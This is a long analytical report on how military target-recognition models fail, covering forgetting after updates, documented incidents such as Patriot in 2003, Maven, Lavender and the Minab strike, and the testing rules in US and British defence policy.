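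The researchers attribute this to narrower margins between classes. With more classes to separate, each one lies closer to its neighbours, so a small shift in a boundary can change answers that it would not have changed before. Similar classes interfere with each other most. In a demonstration with ten classes, adding dogs disrupted what the network had learned about cats. Adding the T-90 to a target list that contains the T-72 might cause similar trouble.

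The remedy adds a constant to the raw scores of the new classes during training and removes it afterwards. For an image from an old class, the correct class must therefore outscore new classes whose scores have been raised, which pushes the network to learn a wider margin for the old classes. The network also learns to imitate two others, the old model and a separately trained new one, so that it still learns the new classes well. The method reduced the negative flip rate from 9.2% to 6.1% without lowering overall accuracy. The developer has to train the extra model and find a suitable constant for each dataset.

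Ricci and colleagues still had all the old training images. If a developer trains only on new images, the training loss doesn't penalize errors on old types, so the network can lower it by labeling everything as one of the new types. Forgetting the old types in this way is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have known about it since 1989, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

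The obvious solution is to keep the old images and retrain on old and new images together. Wang, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *P-SER*, consider this generally impractical for long-serving radar systems, because limits on storage, transmission or operations may make the old data unavailable. This reason is convincing aboard a drone but less so at a developer's own site, where a collection the size of MSTAR takes up very little space. Even there, secrecy or contract terms may prevent the developer from keeping the images.

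Researchers study the problem through class-incremental learning. They train a network on a few target types, add others in steps using few or no old examples, and after each step test it on every type introduced so far. In *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning For Efficient SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues (2025) did this on MSTAR in a project financed by the European Defence Fund. In *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combined four sets of radar images. Wang and colleagues used range profiles of five ship types and of a group of reflectors whose echoes resemble a ship's. A range profile records the strength of the echo at each distance along the radar's line of sight.

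| Study | Types at the start | Types added, one at a time | Lowest final accuracy | Highest final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karantaidis and colleagues | 4 | 6, with five images each | 52.1% | 83.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17 | 7 aircraft, with few images each | 71.6% | 76.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, measured data | 2 | 4, with thousands of profiles each | 43.8% | 76.9% |

On MSTAR, iCaRL had the lowest final score, falling from 99.5% to 52.1%. Karantaidis and colleagues treat the fall as a measure of forgetting, but it also includes failure to learn the new types from five images. If iCaRL had kept its original accuracy on the first four types and scored only about 20% on the six new ones, it would still have averaged 52.1%, assuming each type had equally many test images. A tester needs separate final accuracies for the old and new types to distinguish the two causes.

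Wang and colleagues' results are better evidence of forgetting, because the new types had thousands of training examples. Even their best method often mislabeled early ship types as types added later, as one would expect if new knowledge had overwritten old. Storing a few old examples did not ensure higher accuracy. iCaRL kept 150 profiles of each old type and ended at 53.1%, while DS-AL kept none and reached 75.8%. The comparison does not include a network trained on all six types together, so it is unclear how much accuracy a developer would recover by keeping all the old training data.

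A method whose score falls only slightly can still finish behind others. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, PriViLege lost only 6 points, but it started at 81.1% and finished below their own method, which lost 23. All six methods' final scores were within five points of one another, so the choice of method mattered less than the difficulty of adding types from a few images.

Some results are much better. The score of Karantaidis and colleagues' method fell only from 90.5% to 88.7% when it learned five types and then five more in a single step. *IncSAR* (2024) reports an average accuracy of 97.9% and a fall of 0.2 points. In *STAR-IOD* (2026), a detector for overhead images still scored 81.3% on planes and 82.7% on ships after learning new categories. Developers can limit forgetting, but because results vary, they have to measure it for the particular types they add and the sequence in which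 they add them.

### Frozen, retrained or learning in the field

When an enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage, a force can keep its model unchanged until a replacement is ready, retrain it at intervals, or let each system learn from its own sensor data.

| Approach | Gain against a changing enemy | Difficulty for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | None until replacement, but behaviour stays predictable | Recognising when conditions no longer match the tests |
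| Periodic retraining | Adapts with each release | Finding negative flips in every new version |
| Learning in the field | Could adapt within a mission | No fixed version to test, and few verified labels |

Karantaidis and colleagues argue that current algorithms are limited in practice because they are static. A frozen model repeats the same mistake every time, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit it until the force issues a replacement. But an old test result still applies to a frozen model as long as the operating conditions have not changed. Even when the weights are frozen, a new threshold or revised image-forming software can cause negative flips, so the tester should compare the outputs of the complete system.

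Periodic retraining gives a developer time to combine old and new images, which avoids the conditions that cause the worst forgetting. But every release is still a new model, and checking it takes many images. Ruling out a negative flip rate of 1% or more for one vehicle type with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent images with no flips, because at a 1% rate the chance of seeing none in 299 images is 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. For 40 types, that is about 12,000 images for one set of operating conditions. A tester can reuse them as a regression test for later versions, but they will not show how the model handles whatever the enemy has changed since, so each release also needs some new test images. Yan and colleagues note that even in commercial software, developers update trained models only sporadically because of the risk of such breakages.

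Learning in the field could be the fastest way to adapt, but its conditions are the closest to those of the class-incremental experiments, with a few images of the new type and little or no old data. The system also needs correct labels. If it learns from its own answers, a lorry that it misidentifies as a tank becomes a training example of a tank. Operators can supply labels instead, but automation bias may lead them to confirm the machine's mistakes. Two drones that start with identical software will also diverge as they learn from different data, so test results for one will no longer apply to the other. A drone could run a stored regression test after each update and reject any version that performs worse, but the test would cover only the old conditions.

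The choice also affects how easily corrupted data can affect the model. An enemy who can influence the images or labels used in an update may be able to change what the model learns. Periodic retraining leaves time for people to inspect the data, whereas a system that learns during a mission may act on bad data before anyone sees them. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a related problem in which an update can make a model vulnerable to particular manipulated inputs that the old version would have resisted. Ordinary test images will not reveal this, so testers also need to compare the two versions on manipulated inputs.

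These experiments support retraining a target identification model at intervals on all the available images, and keeping it frozen between releases. Systems in the field can still collect new images for the developer to add to the central training set. Testers can then check the retrained model on each type of target before any unit relies on it.

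## Reports of failures in trials and in war

The experiments described so far used public datasets, so they cannot show whether military systems fail in the same ways. Because armed forces rarely publish their test results, outsiders have to rely on officials' remarks, published inquiries and journalists' unnamed sources. These accounts often lack the details needed to tell whether a failure came from a weak algorithm or a spurious pattern.

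### A missile seen from above

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his account, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included the article in its news roundup. The program performed well at first, when looking for one surface-to-surface missile that the sensor viewed at a slant. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%.

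The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from Simpson's account which change caused the failure. The change in angle alone could have caused it, even if the program had learned no spurious pattern. In Shaya's radar experiment, changing the angle from 15° to 60° cut accuracy from 88% to 22%. The program may also have learned something about the background or the first sensor, but Simpson mentioned no test that would have revealed this.

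The program's confidence worried Simpson more than its accuracy. If most of its confidence scores were close to 90%, a rule that sent every answer scoring below 80% to an analyst would have missed nearly all the mistakes. Simpson said the failure was not the algorithm's fault, "because we fed it the wrong training data". The data may well explain why the program did not recognise the missiles, but they only partly explain its high confidence. An algorithm that could answer "unknown" might have referred some of these images to a person.

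Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator quoted by Defense One, blames training sets that contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Armed forces find this hard to correct because they have few chances to photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, whereas a carmaker can do so with pedestrians and streetlights.

Defense One does not give the number of images, the type of algorithm or the score under the original conditions. It also does not explain what the Air Force counted as a correct answer, so the 75% that were wrong could include missed missiles, false alarms or both. Later retellings contain mistakes. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* misidentified the weapon as a surface-to-air missile. Military Times, writing after the start of the 2026 war with Iran, gave 25% as the accuracy "in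 real conditions", although Simpson was describing a test.

### Maven's accuracy figures

The Pentagon first deployed Project Maven, the programme behind Maven Smart System, to the Middle East in December 2017. A week after combat trials began, its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in ScanEagle drone video with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. This is the earliest public accuracy figure for the project.

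The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, and Military Times was still repeating them two years later. The Maven software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In adverse conditions such as snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

This does not mean that Maven got worse after 2017, because the first test covered broad categories in video from one kind of drone, and the later figures come from a different test with other types of imagery. The percentages also don't show how many false alarms the software raised. Suppose an area contains 10 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, and two programs each find six of the tanks, or 60%. If the first program also labels 1% of the other vehicles as tanks, it adds ten false labels, and most of its tank labels are wrong. If the second mislabels only 0.1%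 of them, it adds one false label, and six of its seven tank labels are right.

Either failure could explain the drop in performance in snow. Snow can hide part of a vehicle, removing information that any algorithm would need, or it can cover the ground that a network had learned to associate with vehicles. A tester could tell the two apart by putting unobscured vehicles on a snowy background, but no such test appears in the public reports.

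Despite these figures, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents the same corps' work with Maven as an example of how the military can use commercial software. Software that misses many objects can still save time if it shows analysts where to look first and they check the rest themselves. It is much less suitable if they assume that an area without labels is empty. The corps also helped test the system on the war in Ukraine, which the corps' commander called "our laboratory", according to the Kyiv Independent, but the results there were mixed.

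No newer public accuracy figure seems to exist. Maven's developers have changed the software since 2024, so the 60% figure is not an estimate of its current accuracy.

### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, identifies the aircraft as a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In another incident, which Fox News also describes, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which bombed the battery's radar.

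Patriot's computers compare the speed, height and path of each radar track with criteria for different kinds of aircraft and missile, then show operators the result as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends a coded "identification friend or foe" challenge, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically.

In 2004, a British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the Tornado's flight path had met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they had to cover many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado did not answer the coded challenge, probably because its equipment had failed, and the battery lacked its full communications links to the wider air-defence network.

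This failure came from classification rules written by engineers, not from a misleading pattern that a network had learned from training images. An advantage of written rules is that engineers can read them, see why a descending aircraft qualifies as a missile, and make them narrower. But narrower rules would also miss some of the real missiles flying towards the battery, so engineers would still have to decide how narrow to make them.

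The US inquiry by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. According to SpaceNews, the board also criticised poor combat identification and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other battlefield sensors.

However, a more active operator might not have judged any better. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". The weakness in identification was also old. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled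 that it had never led to a robust fix.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the share of engagements that hit friendly forces at 18%. This matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven objects shot down, since Fox News counts nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The share of friendly aircraft that Patriot misidentified is a different figure. Calculating it would also require the number of friendly aircraft that the batteries tracked and correctly left alone, which the public accounts do not include. The board's full report is secret.

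### Lavender and the selection of people

According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the Israeli army used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, not to find objects in images. The officers said that the system learned the characteristics of known members and searched for the same ones in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

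The magazine did not obtain a list of the characteristics. It quotes a book in which the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, describes how to build a similar "target machine". His examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to act on the system's output without examining the evidence behind it. For junior suspects, the only remaining check on identity was to confirm that the target was male. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target.

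If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been marked in error. Sampling error adds little uncertainty to that number, since a random sample of 300 would put the accuracy within about three percentage points of 90%. More of the uncertainty comes from what the checkers counted as correct and where the army set the threshold.

The magazine says the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, but one officer took the other 10% to be people outside Hamas's military wing. A civil servant could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to that wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender also said that the training data labelled some civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. The sample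 would then have shown that the system followed its labels, but not that the labels were right.

One officer said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days with too few targets. An accuracy figure applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. Suppose a system marks 20,000 people at a high threshold, and 90% of them are militants. A lower threshold adds 17,000 people, and 60% of those are militants. Overall accuracy falls to 76%, and the number of people marked in error rises from 2,000 to 8,800.

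The errors the officers described resemble reliance on spurious patterns. The system flagged police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants because they communicated in ways similar to militants, and it flagged people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. In each case, a feature associated with militants in the training data also occurred among civilians.

The Israeli army (IDF) denies most of this. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it said it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine every target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

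The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre. In footage that +972 Magazine obtained, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said that his staff rank the results and choose a threshold. He was talking about operations in 2021, though, so the army's statement could refer to a different tool. The lecture still makes it fairly likely that the army has used pattern-based selection at some point. The 90% figure has much weaker support because it comes only from the unnamed officers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims about Lavender without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) nevertheless concluded that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

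### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

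A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, according to Michigan Public (2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had not released its findings or directly accepted blame. Outsiders therefore know about the investigation mainly from unnamed officials.

Their accounts agree that the central error was in the military's main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In 2013 the school and the base were part of one compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and painted play areas. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* explains that a US analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not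 connected to the database planners used to prepare strikes.

Planners also had warnings in the targeting databases, which flagged some Iranian records as out of date and in need of review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved strikes regardless, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". Cohen later reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that by early July nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

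The sources differ more over the role of software. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, wrote in March that the people who compiled and checked the target list were responsible for the mistake. He explains that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas planners would have selected a fixed compound like this one in advance. If a reviewer had noticed something odd, computer vision software could have compared old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this.

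In September Bloomberg published a fuller account from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. According to Free Press Journal's summary in *Minab School Strike*, some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes the software, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. Zee News states that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school.

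These accounts are compatible. The error began with people and records, and on Bloomberg's account some staff then relied on software to catch it. Nothing public shows that an algorithm misidentified the school, so Minab is not a known case of a weak model or a spurious pattern. The closest parallel in target recognition is an out-of-date reference library, where even a perfect matching algorithm gives the wrong answer because the stored entry is wrong. The reported trust in Maven is an unusual form of automation bias, because staff apparently took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, rather than accepting a false warning or label.

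Other safeguards had also weakened. More than 1,000 targets came under attack in the first 24 hours, about one every minute and a half, and officials said this pace left less time for checks. Nobody from the teams that assess risk to civilians reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Until the Pentagon publishes its investigation, outsiders cannot judge which of these lapses mattered most or whether correcting any one of them would have prevented the strike.

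After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. The Decoder describes a similar proposal to check target lists automatically against public services such as Google Maps. Such checks might well have found the school. But to judge them, a force must know how many outdated records they miss as well as what anomalies they find. Staff who already assumed that Maven could spot bad data may now trust it even more.

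### The tank detector that learned the weather

The best-known story about a failed target recogniser has less support than any of these cases. In the usual version, an army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does well on photographs kept out of training but fails on a new set. Someone then notices that in the first set, all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

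Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told the story in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992) but did not name the project or cite a report. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many other versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. These versions differ in the country, the decade and the misleading feature, and he found no original account of the experiment.

The closest thing to a witness is the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled attending a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks. He recalled suggesting from the audience that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If he remembered correctly, the story began as an objection to someone else's result, and no one is known to have tested whether the objection was correct.

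The story is therefore not evidence that a military system failed in this way. The mechanism is real, though, and Shaya's experiments with the vehicles blanked out are better evidence of it, because his code is public and others can repeat the experiments.

### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

These cases show that serious failures happen, even in systems that had passed earlier checks, but not how often. Patriot is the only case with a usable count of engagements, and two of those eleven were against friendly aircraft. Even if the engagements were independent, such a small sample would be consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

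The published cases are also not a fair sample of all failures. Journalists are more likely to hear about an error that kills allies or schoolchildren than about one where software labels a lorry as a tank and an analyst corrects it. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a force can withhold both its failures and its successes. Some errors are never discovered even by the force itself. If a drone destroys a civilian vehicle deep in enemy territory, the attacker may have no way to find out what it was and may record the strike as a success.

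To estimate a failure rate, a force would have to take a random sample of all its system's identifications, including those that led to no attack, and establish what each object was. It would also have to look for targets that the system missed. Without these checks, the number of reported failures does not show how accurate the system is, because it may reflect only how many people use the system or how closely journalists follow it.

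## What military directives and engineering standards require

The Pentagon's main rule on weapons that identify targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing, further testing after changes and, for some weapons, approval by three senior officials. It does not set a minimum accuracy or require a test of whether an algorithm relies on the background to identify a target. British policy and the main safety standards also lack both requirements, so each programme largely decides for itself how good an algorithm has to be.

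### Which systems the US directive covers

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. It defines an autonomous weapon much as Blanchard and Bruun do. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile sent against one column of T-72s is therefore semi-autonomous, while one released to find any T-72 in an area is autonomous, even if both use the same classifier. The testing duties apply to both missiles, but only the autonomous one may need senior approval.

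The directive covers weapon systems that identify or prioritise targets for an operator, but excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. It does not settle whether command software that only advises people, such as Maven, is part of a weapon system. If such software is not, none of the directive's tests apply to it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* also calls for updated definitions.

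### What testers must show before fielding

Every weapon the directive covers must go through developmental and operational testing, however the Pentagon buys it. The tests must give "sufficient confidence", a term the directive does not define, that the weapon will work as expected in realistic environments against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. This requirement is much more demanding than the standard MSTAR exercise.

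For systems that use AI, testers must also confirm that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". If the programme's initial requirements cover only desert and forest, an algorithm that fails in towns can still meet them.

The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it sets no thresholds itself. There is a case for this, because it covers weapons that need different limits, such as a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles and a drone that hunts vehicles in civilian traffic. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. It includes the mission because a weapon that never fired would have no unintended engagements. But without a set threshold for "acceptable", officials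 can come to accept whatever rate the current algorithm achieves.

The directive requires designers to use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit, to a degree that reflects the harm an unintended engagement could do. This could affect the choice of a network or pretrained weights, although the directive has no rules for choosing either. A developer who adapts a commercial foundation model may be unable to meet the requirement if the original team keeps its training data secret.

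The same provision gives testers a reason to look for spurious patterns, as do the duties to test realistically and to analyse unexpected behaviour. None of these requirements specifies a test such as blanking out the vehicle. A programme could comply by testing in several realistic places, and would find a spurious link between vehicle and background only if that link happened not to hold in one of those places.

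### Retesting after a change

The directive requires that "any further changes to the system" after initial operational testing go through appropriate testing to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's operational testing, directs this testing. The quoted phrase is broad enough to cover new weights, thresholds and reference libraries. But the testing only has to show that critical safety features have not degraded, and the directive does not say whether correct identification is one of them. A tester who takes those features to be the shut-off control and the limits on where the weapon may fire could approve an update without looking for negative flips.

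The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* required a regression test of the software after changes, with automated regression tools wherever feasible. The 2023 edition instead requires testers to use the "best-available DoD means and methods", with automated tools such as modelling and simulation. They can still run a regression test, but the directive no longer mentions one specifically.

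The most detailed retesting rules concern operating states, which describe a system's status. In a simple weapon these might be "searching", "tracking" and "engaging", and a state transition matrix would record which state can follow which. Under the director of operational testing's rules, a new or revised state must have its own tests, and a change to the matrix may mean testing the whole system again. Adding an automatic firing mode would probably trigger both rules. Retraining the classifier might not trigger either, because the states and the transitions between them would stay the same even if the new weights made the weapon mistake a bus for a target.

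The directive covers changes outside the software better. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more tests. Before fielding, officials must verify that someone will monitor the environment, the data entering the system and the way units use it. Even an unchanged model could therefore need retesting if the enemy changes its camouflage. The directive does not specify how often to check or how large a change in the data should prompt action.

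The directive also requires that algorithms can be updated. Testers must confirm that they "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and officials must verify before fielding that this is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon that keeps misidentifying a vehicle needs a quick correction, but a developer in a hurry may retrain on the new images alone and cause catastrophic forgetting. The directive requires checks on how quickly a correction can be made, and relies on the general duty to retest to find what the correction has broken.

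### Who approves a new or altered weapon

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the first review. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that adequate test plans exist. For the second review, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the officials check that testers have assessed the weapon's performance and reliability under realistic conditions. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

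A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version and the earlier approval no longer covers them. Moving the weapon from desert to forest could require new approvals, and so could adding a new type of vehicle to its target list. But the directive does not define "substantially", and the breadth of the earlier approval matters as much as the size of the change. If officials approved a weapon for "armoured vehicles in all terrain", few updates would need new approval.

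Retraining is the hardest case. A retrained network has the same design and perhaps the same target list, so it can look like a minor revision, but Yan and colleagues found that retraining alone can cause many negative flips. The share of answers that change would be a better measure of a substantial difference than the developer's description of the update, but the directive does not use such a measure. The service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review and can ask a Pentagon working group for advice on whether a review is necessary. The service that wants the update therefore makes the first judgement about whether it needs approval.

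Weapons exempt from senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target objects rather than people. A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably be exempt, despite the deaths in 2003, but the testing requirements would still apply to it.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate section on testing, so an urgent programme still has to test its weapon and each later change. However, waiving the review removes a check by officials outside the programme on whether those tests were good enough.

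Outsiders cannot see how officials interpret these terms. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Developers therefore have no public precedents to show them what counts as a substantial change.

The directive binds everyone in the department, but it is internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress. In 2026, a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

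Some of the material supporting the directive is weaker or unfinished. The directive's definition of "robust AI" comes from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, and 29 of that plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A separate 2021 memo lists six tenets of responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a congressional watchdog's review of the subject, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo is "not a department instruction".

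### The overdue revision and two newer rules

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new edition had been publicly reported by early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest available.

The White House's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives only a general idea of what might change. It calls for faster adoption and for reliable and robust systems, and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the new edition adopted that definition, testers would also have to test systems outside the conditions listed in the design requirements. The order also seeks to prevent suppliers from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would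 stop a company from quietly replacing a model, provided that the company and the government agreed on what "materially" meant.

A narrower rule, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, already limits repeat reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use "unless a material change creates new risk". The service must also accept test results from other parts of the government when commanders face the same threat. Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* reports that Hegseth issued a corrected version in November.

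The memo weighs the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon, which is reasonable for a base that could come under drone attack at any time. Repeating an identical test would waste time, but nobody can tell whether an update to a learned algorithm creates new risk without testing it. A service could resolve this by running the old and new versions on a stored set of images before deciding whether a full review is necessary. It should also check that another unit's results come from similar operating conditions, since a test in the desert is weak evidence of how the algorithm will perform in a city.

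Another rule, in force since 8 September 2026, covers AI that helps programmers write military software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that people must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The rule is about code, scripts and automated tests, so it does not clearly cover the weights of a retrained classifier. A similar record for every classifier update would let testers check whether the new training images came from only a few places or showed only a few vehicle types.

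### American test guidance and tools

Directive 3000.09 assigns the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to issue guidance on testing AI in weapons. The office's frameworks divide testing into four parts: the model alone, the model inside the complete system, the system with its operators, and the system and operators in operational conditions. This order helps testers locate a fault. If a model does well alone but badly in the complete system, for example, the cause may be the software that prepares its images. The frameworks are guidance, and each programme decides which measures to use and what results to accept.

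The office also sponsors free test software through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. One tool, Dataeval, can measure how strongly a recorded factor such as terrain goes with the target label. It uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two equally common vehicle types, with a share q of each type on its unusual ground, the mutual information between type and terrain is

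I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

In the earlier example, where 5% of each type stood on unusual ground, this gives 0.71 bits. The value ranges from 0, when each type stands equally often on both grounds, to 1 bit, when terrain always reveals the type. A developer could run this check before training, but only if someone has recorded the terrain in each image. It cannot detect background differences that nobody recorded.

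Other tools from the same programme alter images to imitate changes in sensors or weather, or map the pixels that most influenced an answer. Together they could reveal much of what Shaya and Li and colleagues found in the public radar datasets. The directive requires the CDAO to help develop common tools but does not require anyone to use them.

### British, European and IEEE documents

Britain's main policy on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry and armed forces, so it covers decision support software as well as weapons. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Teams must assess a project's ethical risks, and greater risks require approval at a higher level. Teams must also show that a system is reliable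 and keep that assurance up to date throughout the system's life.

JSP 936 is binding policy within the British Ministry of Defence and applies to suppliers through their contracts. It gives British officials a clearer basis than the American Directive 3000.09 for questioning an update to target-listing software. Like the directive, though, it leaves the acceptable error rate to the people responsible for each system.

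NATO and the European Defence Agency provide less specific guidance. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability. The agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025. Neither document sets a minimum score for target identification. Member states remain responsible for approving their own weapons.

In October 2024 the professional engineering body IEEE published a white paper, *A Framework for Human Decision-Making Through the Lifecycle of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems in Defense Applications*, which sets out the decisions that people have to make from a system's early planning to its retirement. It is useful for choosing a base algorithm because it covers choices that designers make years before an operator sees a target. An armed force could use it to record who accepted a set of pretrained weights and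 what that person knew about them. But the paper is guidance, not a standard, so a developer cannot be certified against it.

### System safety

Directive 3000.09 refers to MIL-STD-882E, the US military's 2012 standard for system safety. Engineers using it identify hazards, rate the severity and probability of each, reduce the risk, and have an official accept the remaining risk. A misidentification that could kill someone counts as "catastrophic", the most severe of four categories.

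The standard gives example numbers for its probability levels. A "remote" event has a chance of less than one in 1,000, but at least one in a million, over the life of an item. If the outcome would be catastrophic, that is still a "serious" risk, the second-highest of four levels. A weapon might make 1,000 identifications in its life, any of which could be fatal if wrong. Keeping the lifetime chance of a mistake below one in 1,000 would then require an error rate below about one in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million independent test images without an error. No public collection of military vehicle images is close to that size.

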